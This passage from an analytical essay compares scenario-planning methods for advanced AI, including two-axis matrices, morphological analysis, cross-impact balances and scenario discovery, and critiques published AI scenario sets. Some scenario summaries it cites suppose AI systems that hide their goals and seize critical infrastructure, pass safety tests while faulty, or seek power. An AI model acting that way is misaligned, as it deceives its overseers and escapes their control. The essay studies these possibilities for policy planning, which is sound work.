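| 6 | D, G, I, J |

Any two uncertainties appear in all four combinations of high and low. Both are high in scenario 1. Each is high in the same number of scenarios, but not in exactly the same ones, so each is high in at least one scenario where the other is low. Because the two sets of "high" scenarios share scenario 1, they contain at most five scenarios between them, which leaves at least one where both uncertainties are low.

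Scenario 1 can be the world the team finds most plausible, even though it looks extreme, because the team decides which outcome of each uncertainty to call high. The team can then build the other scenarios from it.

Fixing an inconsistent combination can remove others from the design. In the table, scenario 3 is the only one where A is high and B is low. If those outcomes can't occur together, the team might make B high in scenario 3. But this is also the only scenario where E is high and B is low, and the only one where B and J are both low, so the change would remove those two combinations as well. The team could look for a different arrangement or add a seventh scenario. Six scenarios also can't show every combination of high and low outcomes for three uncertainties, because there are eight.

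### Choosing scenarios that differ

Other researchers choose scenarios by how much they differ from one another. A simple measure is the number of uncertainties on which two scenarios differ. If a matrix holds seven of nine uncertainties fixed, any two of its scenarios differ on only one or two. Four scenarios can differ much more if the nine uncertainties are divided into three groups of three. One scenario has all three groups high, and each of the others has a different group high and the other two low. Any two of these scenarios differ on six uncertainties.

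This set can still be a two-by-two matrix, with one axis from the first group and one from the second. So a matrix doesn't have to be narrow if its authors fill in the other uncertainties well. But the uncertainties in a group always move together, so readers never see what happens if one changes alone.

With real uncertainties, planners need a computer to search for a small, diverse set of scenarios. In *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques*, Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2015) observe that even a fairly small number of dimensions can leave hundreds or thousands of plausible scenarios after morphological analysis. They designed software that searches for a small set that is as diverse as possible, while tolerating uncertainty about how to define the factors and which combinations stakeholders would consider diverse. CGIAR, an agricultural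 research partnership, and its partners used the software for regional scenarios about food security, livelihoods and environmental change.

Without such a search, scenario sets may be less varied than their authors suppose. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) raises concerns about sets that stay close to business as usual or arbitrarily mix cautious and extreme scenarios. It tests the storylines behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's emissions scenarios and finds that they were not as diverse as they could have been. The problem may not be universal. *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024) finds that six major global sets did relatively well, but also warns that a larger set may cover more possibilities while containing more repetition.

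Seeve and Vilkkumaa note that maximising the differences between scenarios may leave out some outcomes entirely, including ones that participants thought important. In their method, people rate how well each pair of outcomes fits together, from −3 to 3, and a program averages the ratings for each combination of outcomes. From the most consistent combinations, it picks the smallest set in which every outcome appears at least once. This is a much weaker requirement than covering every pair of outcomes. With binary uncertainties, one combination and its exact opposite would satisfy it.

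The ratings also take a lot of work. Aalto and colleagues calculate that ten uncertainties with four outcomes each require 720 ratings, whereas their own method needs 45 correlations. A team with a two-by-two matrix has only one pair of axes to check. But the extra work may reveal important factors and outcomes that intuition missed. Hughes (2011), in *The methodological basis for low carbon scenarios*, reports that this was partly why the French planner Michel Godet used computer tools.

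Two very different worlds might also call for the same policy. In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) therefore look for scenarios that expose a proposed policy's weaknesses as well as scenarios that differ from one another.

### How many scenarios people can use

A defender of the matrix could reply that none of this matters, because people can remember and compare only a few scenarios. Four scenarios already require six pairwise comparisons, and six require fifteen.

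The reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Seeve and Vilkkumaa cite earlier work for the claim that people find it difficult to compare many qualitatively different scenarios, and most methods aim for three to five. Aalto and colleagues set their limit at six, citing a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. But Miller was writing about tasks such as telling tones apart and repeating short lists, which are very different from reading scenarios at work. Wack's complaint about Shell's six scenarios is more relevant, but it comes from one company, and he didn't blame only their number. A direct test would give similar groups of managers four or six scenarios about the same problem and compare what they remembered and decided.

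Even if people can consider only a few scenarios at once, four scenarios can differ on nine uncertainties as easily as on two. Wright and colleagues argue that because human thinking is limited, people should break a complex problem into smaller judgements and combine them afterwards. On this view, a team should combine the judgements on paper or with a computer and show readers only the few scenarios that result.

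The stronger defence of two axes is that people can follow them. Seeve and Vilkkumaa accept that opaque modelling can make participants trust the scenarios less, and they built an interactive map partly for that reason. A minister can see from a grid how two uncertainties produced four scenarios, and can object to the choice of either uncertainty. If a program had picked four of the 512 combinations of nine uncertainties, the minister would have to take much more on trust.

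## How do AI scenario projects handle more than two uncertainties?

Three projects on advanced AI began with five to fourteen uncertainties and ended with four or five scenarios each. All three started from morphological analysis, but one narrowed down the combinations mainly by discussion, one by a vote and one by computer. Two other methods, cross-impact balances and scenario discovery, could replace some of the judgement involved, although they need information about AI that may not exist.

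### How morphological analysis works

The Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky devised morphological analysis for problems with many dimensions that are hard to measure. An analyst finds inconsistent combinations by checking whether each pair of possible states could occur together. An impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it.

Checking which pairs of outcomes can't occur together saves a lot of work. With nine yes-or-no variables, ruling out one pair removes 128 of the 512 combinations, because the other seven variables can take either value. Ruling out a set of three outcomes removes 64.

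### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used morphological analysis for *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025). It wanted a method that could handle "multiple dimensions beyond simple two-axis frameworks" because it thought AI was complex, with technical progress, geopolitics and regulation all uncertain. The example of Norwegian security planners, who had used the method before, also encouraged CFG.

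The team first listed parameters that could change a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what an international agreement should cover. It reports 25, although its published lists contain 22. It kept nine, chosen to be as causally independent as possible, and gave each a yes-or-no definition.

| Parameter | The answer is "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI agents reliably do common, well-defined cognitive tasks of more than five steps |
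| Automated AI R&D | AI agents could make AI research and development at least three times faster, even if nobody uses them for it |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead | The best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one |
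| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations |
| US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to gain a decisive advantage through AI |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts advanced AI development |

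CFG rejected the other parameters because of their place in the causal chain. It classed public backlash as upstream, since backlash matters mainly by making a treaty or a halt in progress more likely, and job losses as downstream, since they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. This is a sensible way to avoid double counting, but the team still used some of the rejected parameters in its stories. A shortage of training data, which it had classed as upstream, helps explain why progress slows in the Plateau scenario, and another scenario includes an invasion of Taiwan.

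### From 512 combinations to ten narratives

The team looked at pairs and triplets of outcomes and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It describes four exclusions:

- **No automated R&D and no scalable alignment.** Alignment would matter less in this world, because AI systems would probably be less capable.
- **A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead and no multilateral agreement.** The team assumed that these could not all be true at once.
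- **Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.** The team considered this plausible, but thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios.
- **US–China rivalry without automated R&D.** Governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a national security priority without rapid gains from automated research.

Only the second exclusion is mainly about logical consistency, and even that depends on how the definitions are read. An American front-runner would be at least a year ahead of China, so the US lead couldn't be narrow. But a Chinese front-runner would satisfy both definitions if "less than a year ahead" includes being behind. On that reading, the exclusion removes every world in which China leads by a year and there is no treaty. The fourth exclusion would also remove worlds close to two of Sullivan and Feldman's eight, in which China races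 even though AI stays bounded.

CFG may have meant these four rules as examples. The following calculation, which is not CFG's own, treats them as strict and as the only rules. The first and fourth both concern automated R&D. If R&D is automated, alignment and rivalry can each go either way, which gives four combinations. If it isn't, alignment must be solved and rivalry absent, which leaves one. So five of the eight combinations of these three parameters remain. Seven of eight remain for the front-runner, the US lead and the treaty, and three of four for open weights and guardrails. No rule restricts agents, so both outcomes remain. The total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations.

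(The notation for the third rule has the guardrails failing, which is the opposite of the explanation beside it. Either version removes one pair out of four, so the total is the same.)

Read strictly, CFG's rules oddly imply that alignment has been solved in every world without automated R&D. CFG probably meant that its scenarios could ignore alignment in those worlds. That reading would leave the same number of distinct cases, but it shows that the rules were more aids to discussion than claims about what could happen.

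Even with strict rules, the team would have had to reduce 210 combinations to about ten narratives by judgement. It decided which situations it had to include, such as a US–China conflict with automated R&D, a slim American lead and no treaty. It then asked whether changing another parameter, such as open-weight models, would matter to policymakers. If not, it merged the variation into another scenario. From the start, it expected readers to manage about ten scenarios at most.

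Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government commented on the drafts. CFG excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep the group independent of commercial interests. The comments changed the scenarios substantially. The first version of Arms Race assumed that competition would lead to acute conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was just as plausible, so the team wrote both endings. The team also revised an ending of Take-off after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open models. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each, and at least some of those endings came from expert comments and recent events rather than from the 512 combinations.

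To estimate the largest training run in each year, the team assumed that computing power would initially grow by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off, with slower growth later. These estimates make the scenarios easier to compare, but they can't be evidence for them, because the team chose the growth rates to fit narratives it had already written.

### What two axes can display

CFG's *The future of AI*, the page that introduces the finished scenarios, describes them as based on two variables: how concentrated development is and whether automated research makes progress fast. The page also mentions that the underlying framework includes more factors, but a reader who missed that sentence would think the scenarios came from an ordinary two-by-two matrix, even though there is one more than the four such a matrix produces.

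The two axes help a reader see at a glance which scenarios are alike in speed and concentration, and whether a set leaves part of the range empty. But scenarios close together on the grid may need different policies. In A Bright Winter, one ending of Plateau, an enormous training run in 2027 disappoints and investors panic, but people gradually adopt cheap, modest AI and mostly benefit from it. In Decentralised Mayhem, the other ending, the same run succeeds. A rival soon releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good, a research group breaks its safeguards, and hackers use it to overwhelm small companies and local governments. Both endings are gradual and have many developers. They differ mostly in whether open models are dangerous, which neither axis measures.

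The size of an area on the grid also doesn't show how many futures it contains. Under the strict rules above, 168 of the 210 combinations include automated R&D and 42 don't, but the fast and gradual halves of the grid would look equally large.

### The British government's five worlds

The British government's science office, GO-Science, made its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit, and published it as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The project used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. The office tested each outcome against every other, which left 13 combinations, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the project.

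The project selected five varied scenarios. In *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, people release powerful open-source models that nobody can fully control. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, technology firms automate jobs with narrow systems and face a public backlash. *AI "Wild West"* has many moderately capable systems, some made for criminals. In *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, the economy comes to depend on a system that may be too general for anyone to evaluate fully. In *AI Disappoints*, progress is slow and investors lose interest.

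None of the five worlds scores above 3 out of 5 for international cooperation, and none is largely benign. This was partly deliberate. GO-Science left out any new action by the British government so that officials could test their own policies against each world, and most of its experts thought AI would go badly without such action. Leaving this out avoids the problem with RAND's centralisation axis, which American policy could move. But without a benign world, officials can't use the set to see which of their policies would be unnecessary or harmful if things went well.

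GO-Science's June 2026 edition keeps the method but separates job losses from adoption, which makes six uncertainties. It also adds a more favourable scenario, Augmented Growth. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
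| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a high score for security means AI systems do what people intend and cause few serious harms. The scores are relative to what is plausible by 2030, so even a 1 for capability means systems much better than those of 2026.

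In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, firms give AI little autonomy and most jobs survive. In Open Frontier, AI is as capable as in Slow Burn, but open models nearly match closed ones, so businesses get cheap AI and criminals get better weapons. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI is as capable as in Augmented Growth, and two American companies control the leading systems. Firms replace many workers, only half of whom find new jobs. In Take-Off, AI surpasses experts at almost everything from 2029, and the leading system hides its goals while it gains control of critical infrastructure.

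GO-Science groups the worlds by whether progress slows, continues or takes off, so capability is the main axis and the other uncertainties vary within each group. An official can compare Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy to see two outcomes for the same technology. But the two worlds differ on all five of the other uncertainties, so the official can't tell whether concentration, poor cooperation or faster adoption causes most of the job losses.

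Readers can also use the table to find missing combinations that they could overlook in the narratives, and write those scenarios themselves. The only scenario with a capability score of 5 has a security score of 1, so none combines extremely capable AI with reliable control. The older set included one that did, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. It also had a scenario where extremely capable AI was widely accessible, which the new set lacks. In the new set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has high adoption, though GO-Science acknowledges that strong AI might coexist with weak adoption if laws, costs or distrust limited its use.

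Users can reduce the set further. The Department of Health and Social Care treated high capability as a baseline, kept the three more advanced worlds and asked how well the health system would use AI in each. In effect, it turned capability from a critical uncertainty into a predetermined element. This simplified its work, but it meant the department never tested a plan that depended on capable AI against a world where progress had slowed.

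### An expert survey and 15 million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a computer for more of the work. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress, the type of race between developers and the strength of governance, each with three or four possible conditions. Their calculation uses four dimensions with four conditions and ten with three, which gives 46 conditions and 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, combinations. Elsewhere they usually give the total as 47 conditions, and sometimes as 42.

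Kilian and colleagues recruited people from universities, AI companies, groups working on existential risk, and AI alignment forums. They received 79 surveys about how likely each condition was and 42 about how large its impact would be. Some respondents found impact much harder to judge. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample. Recruiting through forums and conferences on AI risk probably also attracted people who were already worried.

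The respondents thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years, with a likelihood of 66%. They gave a fast takeoff a likelihood of only 45%, but rated its impact at 0.88 out of 1, the highest impact of the four takeoff speeds. They thought it more likely that several powers would share advanced AI (66%) than that one would control it (38%). Systems that seek influence or power scored high on both likelihood (65%) and impact (0.84). Each likelihood is a separate rating, so the figures for the three possible arrival times add up to 151%. The ratings date from 2022, and two of the British government's 2026 scenarios already have AI doing most remote work by 2030.

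Kilian and colleagues made scenarios by pairing the conditions and averaging their scores. For example, AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53. A clustering algorithm then sorted the pairs into groups with similar scores. The analyst must set the number of groups in advance, and the study settled on four scenarios.

- **Balancing Act:** countries turn inward, and advanced AI arrives slowly, after about 2062.
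- **Accelerating Change:** blocs of countries compete, technology companies become monopolies, and institutions can't keep up.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** advanced AI emerges from a large network of fairly limited agents.
- **Emergence:** a non-Western state or company makes a sudden breakthrough during an arms race. The respondents' scores made this the least likely scenario and the one with the greatest impact.

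Averaging the ratings is the weak point. If AGI and a competitive takeoff were independent, and the ratings were probabilities, the chance of both would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 28%. More importantly, nobody asked the respondents whether any two conditions would occur together, so two conditions could be grouped because they had similar scores, even if neither made the other more likely. The study reports correlations as high as 0.99 between dimensions, but those measure how similarly the ratings moved, not whether one development would cause another. The finished scenarios are still coherent, probably because the researchers knew how to connect the conditions.

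Even after considering 15 million combinations, Kilian and colleagues summarise their four futures mainly by how fast AI takes off and how widely it spreads. CFG uses nearly the same two variables for its display.

### Does a combination support itself?

Researchers use morphological analysis to check whether two outcomes can occur together, and a cross-impact balance to check whether the other developments in a scenario would push towards each outcome or away from it. Cross-impact analysis dates from 1968, but critics objected to its use of experts' rough judgements in complicated calculations. In 2001, the German researcher Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed the cross-impact balance, which only adds the judgements up.

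In this invented example with three variables, experts score how strongly each outcome of one variable promotes (+) or hinders (−) the outcomes of the others, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. The table's columns show only one outcome for each variable, and the opposite outcome gets the opposite score. For instance, fast progress has a score of +2 for its effect on a race between governments, so its score for cooperation is −2.

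| If this happens | Progress is fast | Governments race | Alignment fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | – | +2 | +1 |
| Progress is slow | – | −1 | −1 |
| Governments race | +2 | – | +2 |
| Governments cooperate | −2 | – | −2 |
| Alignment holds | +1 | 0 | – |
| Alignment fails | −1 | −1 | – |

To test a scenario with fast progress, racing governments and successful alignment, analysts add up the three matching rows. Fast progress gets 2 + 1 = 3 and the race gets 2 + 0 = 2, so the rest of the scenario supports both. But failed alignment gets 1 + 2 = 3, so the scenario, in which alignment succeeds, contradicts the experts' judgements.

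Weimer-Jehle (2009) states the general rule in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*. C_ij(k, l) is the effect of outcome k of variable i on outcome l of variable j. In a scenario z, where z_i is the outcome of variable i, the score of outcome l of variable j is Σ_i C_ij(z_i, l). The scenario is consistent if, for every variable j, z_j scores at least as high as every other outcome of j.

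Only two of the eight combinations in the example are consistent. In one, progress is fast, governments race and alignment fails. In the other, progress is slow, governments cooperate and alignment holds. In Weimer-Jehle's own example, five acquaintances can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, and only two of the 243 combinations are consistent. In both, two people who don't influence each other directly still hold matching opinions, because each is connected to the others. Checking each pair separately would probably miss such an indirect link.

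The analyst can also start from an inconsistent scenario, change each contradicted outcome to the one with the highest score, then test the new scenario and repeat the process. Changing the alignment outcome to failure is enough to make the rejected scenario above consistent. In other cases, the changes repeat in a cycle without reaching a consistent scenario.

The method's results depend heavily on the scores. If the experts decided that fast progress would help alignment by 2 instead of harming it by 1, successful and failed alignment would tie in the rejected scenario, which would be enough for the scenario to pass. AI researchers disagree about this kind of effect, including whether it is positive or negative, and they have no earlier transitions to advanced AI from which to estimate it. Experts would also have to agree on 288 scores for CFG's nine parameters, or 144 if opposite outcomes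 always got opposite scores. And because the method adds up separate effects, it can't easily represent a case where fast progress helps only if alignment already holds.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends the wider family of cross-impact analysis to companies trying to build AGI. For example, before releasing a model, a company could examine how the release might affect its rivals' releases and funding, and the founding of new companies. The review warns that the technique is very complex and suggests keeping it for particularly important decisions. It also cites a 2023 study that used cross-impact analysis for scenarios of the global AI landscape and found that different clusters carried different risks. That description fits Kilian and colleagues' project, though the project averaged people's ratings, which is a much weaker test than asking them about influences directly.

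AI could also supply the scores. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines simulated experts with cross-impact balances to build scenarios covering 2025 to 2050. It adds random shocks to test whether the consistent scenarios still hold when events differ from the experts' judgements. Simulated panels would make filling in 288 scores much less work. But twenty simulated experts running on the same model may make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among twenty people.

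### Finding the futures in which a policy fails

Scenario discovery starts with a policy. Bryant's *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* describes it as using algorithms to find plausible conditions that may lead to unacceptable results, so that decision makers can prepare for them. Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the approach in *Thinking inside the box* (2010). It built on Lempert's *A new decision sciences for complex systems* (2002), which proposed comparing policies across large numbers of computer experiments instead of looking for the best policy under a single forecast.

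Suppose the invented government plans a testing institute with 50 staff. It counts the plan as a failure if public services use any frontier model for more than three months before the institute has tested it. The government needs a computer model that calculates this delay from inputs such as the number of developers, the time between releases and the hours each test takes. It gives every uncertain input a range and runs the computer model 1,000 times with different values from those ranges. The plan fails in 200 runs.

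An algorithm then looks for what the failures have in common. TMIP-EMAT, a set of modelling tools, explains how one popular algorithm does this. The algorithm starts with a box that contains all the runs and tries cutting a thin slice off each side, for example the runs with the fewest developers. It keeps the cut that most increases the share of failures in the box, and repeats until it meets a stopping rule.

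Suppose the first cuts remove every run with fewer than 12 developers, leaving 500 runs, including 180 of the failures. Further cuts remove the runs where developers release models less than twice a year, leaving 200 runs, including 160 of the failures. The government now has a scenario with at least 12 developers that each release at least two models a year. It contains 80% of all failures, and the plan fails in 80% of the runs inside it. More cuts might raise the failure rate inside the scenario, but they would probably leave out more of the failures and make the scenario harder to explain.

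The two conditions could be the axes of a matrix, with the dangerous scenario in one corner. The government would have found them by testing its plan rather than by ranking driving forces in a workshop. A different plan might have failed for different reasons and produced different axes. Finding conditions this way is a good answer to the complaint, listed in *Scenario discovery* (2025), that people often see traditional scenarios as arbitrary or biased. It also allows more than two conditions when two don't explain enough of the failures.

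Free software for scenario discovery includes EMA Workbench, whose *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* works through Bryant and Lempert's original data. In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) tested the results of scenario discovery in two experiments, interviewed decision makers, and found that users preferred more accurate scenarios.

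The harder requirement is a model worth running 1,000 times. Uncertain Futures lists climate adaptation and water management among the applications of *scenario discovery*. In these fields, planners can calculate, for example, how much water a reservoir will hold after a dry year. Nobody has comparable equations for how AI capabilities, company behaviour and international politics affect each other. If an analyst leaves a cause of failure out of the model, the algorithm can't find it, however many times the model runs. A simulation of the testing institute might never reveal the problem in Banyan, where the faulty AI model passes its tests, unless somebody had included deceptive AI models in the simulation.

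Narrower questions are more promising. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that forecasters already have models based on computing power, but that most forecasting methods predict when AI will demonstrate a capability. Fewer predict when people will deploy it or how society will change. The government could use an existing forecast of how often stronger models will appear, but would have to make its own assumptions about how quickly hospitals and ministries will adopt them. The review suggests agent-based models, which simulate many individuals or organisations, as a complement to existing forecasts. Scenario discovery could search the results of such a model, and would at least show which assumptions about adoption mattered most to the plan.

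## Can two axes describe transformative change?

A team could use a computer to find its two most important uncertainties, check that all four combinations are possible, and still have a matrix that can't describe transformative AI. The matrix depends on four assumptions: the question on each axis means the same thing in all four worlds, it matters in all of them, the answer to one question doesn't settle the other, and planners mainly need to know how things stand at the end of the period. Transformative AI could make each of these assumptions false.

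### When an axis loses its meaning

The World Economic Forum's "workforce readiness" axis represents how widespread the skills for an AI economy are. It is a sensible axis while people do much of the work. But if machines did every job better and more cheaply, a country's level of training would not affect which jobs it had, so two of the four cells would describe the same world.

The readiness axis might gradually matter less as machines take over more tasks. Suppose ready workers produce 50% more than unready ones on each task, and a country's output is the sum of equally important tasks. Readiness then raises output by 40% if people do 80% of the tasks, by 25% if they do half, and by 1% if they do 2%. But a sum may be the wrong model. If every product needs all the tasks, the last 2% that people do limits total output, and ready workers could still raise it by 50%. Readiness would then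 matter until machines could do every task.

The Forum could also reply that its scenarios stop in 2030, when people still do a large share of the work in all four. An axis only has to stay meaningful for the period the scenarios cover, though a planner who used this one for 2045 would be taking a risk.

For longer periods, a team can choose an axis less tied to today's economy. Wright and Goodwin (2009), in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, argue that nobody can predict particular inventions, but that people will keep trying to meet the same needs, from food and safety to esteem and self-fulfilment. If international air travel ended, for example, managers would still want to meet their foreign colleagues face to face, so video conferencing would boom. By this reasoning, an axis for whether people have a secure income should stay relevant longer than one for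 whether they have the right skills. But the reasoning assumes that human motives will keep shaping the future, which Wright and Goodwin regard as almost certain. That assumption is no longer safe in the British government's Take-Off scenario, where an AI system with hidden goals gains control of critical infrastructure.

### When a question arises in only some worlds

Suppose a team crosses whether AI systems take over AI research with whether anyone can align superhuman systems.

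| | Superhuman systems can be aligned | Superhuman systems can't be aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **AI research is automated** | Rapid progress, and the systems do what their developers intend | Rapid progress, and the systems pursue other goals |
| **AI research is never automated** | Progress at a human pace, with few or no superhuman systems | Much the same world |

Alignment of superhuman systems matters far less in the bottom row, so the team has written nearly the same scenario twice. The Centre for Future Generations excluded the bottom right-hand combination for a similar reason. A tree avoids the repetition by asking each question only where the answer matters:

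```
Is AI research automated?
├── Yes: can anyone align superhuman systems?
│   ├── Yes: rapid progress under human control
│   └── No: rapid progress that people can't control
└── No: can many countries build frontier AI?
    ├── Yes: many suppliers of modest AI
    └── No: a few suppliers of modest AI
```

The tree also has four endings, but it covers three uncertainties. If each question arises only after one particular answer to the previous one, n questions give n + 1 endings, while a grid gives 2ⁿ cells. The Mont Fleur group therefore needed 4 scenarios instead of 8, and five questions would need 6 instead of 32.

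Trees also make it easier to assign probabilities. If automated research has a 50% chance of happening, and alignment would then have a 40% chance of failing, the uncontrolled world has a 20% chance (these numbers are also invented). Filling in the grid would also require estimating how likely alignment is to fail for superhuman systems that may not exist.

A defender of the grid can reply that the bottom row does contain two worlds. People might still build superhuman systems without automating research, though more slowly, and less capable systems can also hide their faults. The invented government's definition of alignment covered the most capable systems of the day, whatever their level, so the question of whether systems were aligned applied in all four of its worlds. Rewording an axis this way is often easier than drawing a tree.

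A tree can also leave out important possibilities. The one above divides only the slow branch by how many countries can build frontier AI, although this number would matter at least as much on the fast branch. Its branches also never rejoin, so it can't show a fast path that later slows. If governments banned automated research after an accident, the world might come to resemble the slow branch, but with a dangerous system already in existence.

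### When AI drives the other axis

According to Wright and Goodwin, planners are supposed to find two separate causes by drawing arrows between forces that influence each other and grouping the linked forces into clusters. These clusters should be largely independent, and two of them become the axes.

Transformative AI makes it difficult to find two separate axes because it affects so much at once. A team would draw arrows from AI to employment, military power, public trust and almost everything else on its list, and might end up with a single cluster and nothing left for a second axis.

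Suppose the team crosses the pace of AI progress with political stability anyway. Fast progress might put millions of people out of work and bring down governments. Unstable governments might instead fail to regulate AI, letting it progress faster. Or a rivalry between great powers might cause both fast progress and instability. Any of the three could produce the same correlation between the axes and the same four worlds. But slowing AI would calm politics only in the first case. If the cause were rivalry, an agreement between the powers would do more good. An official can't choose between these policies from the matrix alone, because its cells show which outcomes occur together but not why.

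The best reply is that AI can influence the second axis as long as it doesn't determine it. Unemployment would be a poor second axis because it depends so heavily on what AI can do. Whether people who lose their jobs keep an income is better, because it also depends on elections and tax law, so outcomes could differ between two countries with the same job losses. Shell's planners did something similar in 1973, when they took the oil disruption as given and asked how each country would respond. This works less well if AI also changes how people vote and legislate, but few developments would leave no political choices at all.

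### When the route matters as much as the destination

Each cell describes the world at the end of the period. The two invented histories below both end in the Sequoia cell, where three companies train every frontier model and those models remain aligned.

| | Concentration comes first | Alignment comes first |
|---|---|---|
| **2027** | More than twenty developers, and nobody can make the strongest models reliable | The same |
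| **2029** | All but three developers run out of money | Researchers publish an alignment method that every developer adopts |
| **2029–2034** | Three companies sell unreliable systems to public services | Twenty developers sell obedient systems, some of them to criminals |
| **2034** | The three companies solve alignment | Three companies finish buying up the others |
| **What the government needs in 2029** | Auditors inside three companies, and a backup for public services | Police who can handle automated fraud, and the power to block mergers |

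The first history passes through Banyan and the second through Birch. A government that prepared only for 2036 would worry about high prices from three reliable suppliers and be unprepared for the five years before 2036. Merger rules introduced in 2029 would be too late to help in the first history. If either history took nine months instead of nine years, the government would have no time to hire anyone and would have to rely on its existing powers and agreements.

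With two changes there are two possible orders. With nine there are 362,880 (9 factorial), though most of the differences wouldn't affect policy.

A cell labeled "fast progress" can also be too vague, because it can include worlds with and without feedback, which need very different preparations. Suppose AI capability doubles every 12 months in one world. In another, AI speeds up its own development, so the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. After two years, the first world has had 2 doublings and the second about 2.3, and a team would call progress fast in both. After four years, the first has had 4 and the second about 7.2. In the second world, n doublings take 60 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) months, so the number of doublings would become infinite at five years. Something like a shortage of chips would have to slow progress before then.

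Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, use the atomic bomb to show how much timing can matter. Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the first bomb exploded in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over. Virmajoki and Laakkonen imagine that countries had built the bomb in the early 1930s instead, during the Great Depression and the growth of extremist movements. Governments might have used it in regional wars, or fear of it might have prevented a larger one. They claim the same weapon would have had a very different effect, though they don't claim to know which.

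A matrix can cover how each future comes about, because a scenario is supposed to include its history and the cell is only a heading for that story. A team can also draw routes across the grid, for example from Hazel through Banyan to Sequoia. But teams usually write one story per cell, and readers may take it for the only path to that outcome. Where the order of events would change a policy, a second story with a different order is worth writing.

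### Do plausibility judgements exclude extreme change?

Axis ends are supposed to be extreme but still highly plausible, and for transformative AI these requirements may conflict. Derbyshire (2016), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who measured how implausible an outcome is by how surprised people think they would be if it happened while they still saw the world as they do today. Their answers range from no surprise to complete astonishment.

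These answers depend on what people currently believe. Wright and Goodwin borrow an example from the writer Nassim Taleb, who imagines a scholar in the forecasting department of a medieval university. To foresee the modern world, the scholar would have to think of electricity, aeroplanes and the internet, and anyone who understood these well enough to predict them could start building them. Electric light would presumably have astonished the scholar, and an economy that grows 30% a year might astonish workshop participants just as much, but their astonishment is not evidence against either one.

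Intuitive logics also excludes events that no chain of causes connects to the present. Wright and Goodwin explain that this is why scenarios can't include the meteor strikes or alien invasions that participants sometimes proposed in exercises with a British defence company. Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *Augmenting the intuitive logics scenario planning method for a more comprehensive analysis*, find that in practice the method concentrates too much on one kind of cause. Participants also tend to repeat what is in the news and to choose familiar economic factors such as interest rates.

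Extreme AI progress should pass the causal test more easily than a meteor strike would, because people can describe a path from AI that helps researchers to AI that replaces them, even if they disagree about how far the world will follow it. It is more likely to fail the surprise test.

But Shackle's approach can also protect surprising outcomes. Probabilities have to add up to 100%, so if a team gives three outcomes 50%, 30% and 20%, and somebody proposes a fourth with a 10% chance, the others have to shrink. Surprise ratings don't have to add up to anything, so a participant can propose superintelligence without lowering the ratings of everyone else's scenarios. A team using probabilities could avoid this problem by setting aside 10% for "something else" and taking the probability of any new outcome from that. Shackle thought this merely admitted that the list was incomplete. Admitting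 that is useful, though, and the main difficulty is knowing how much to set aside.

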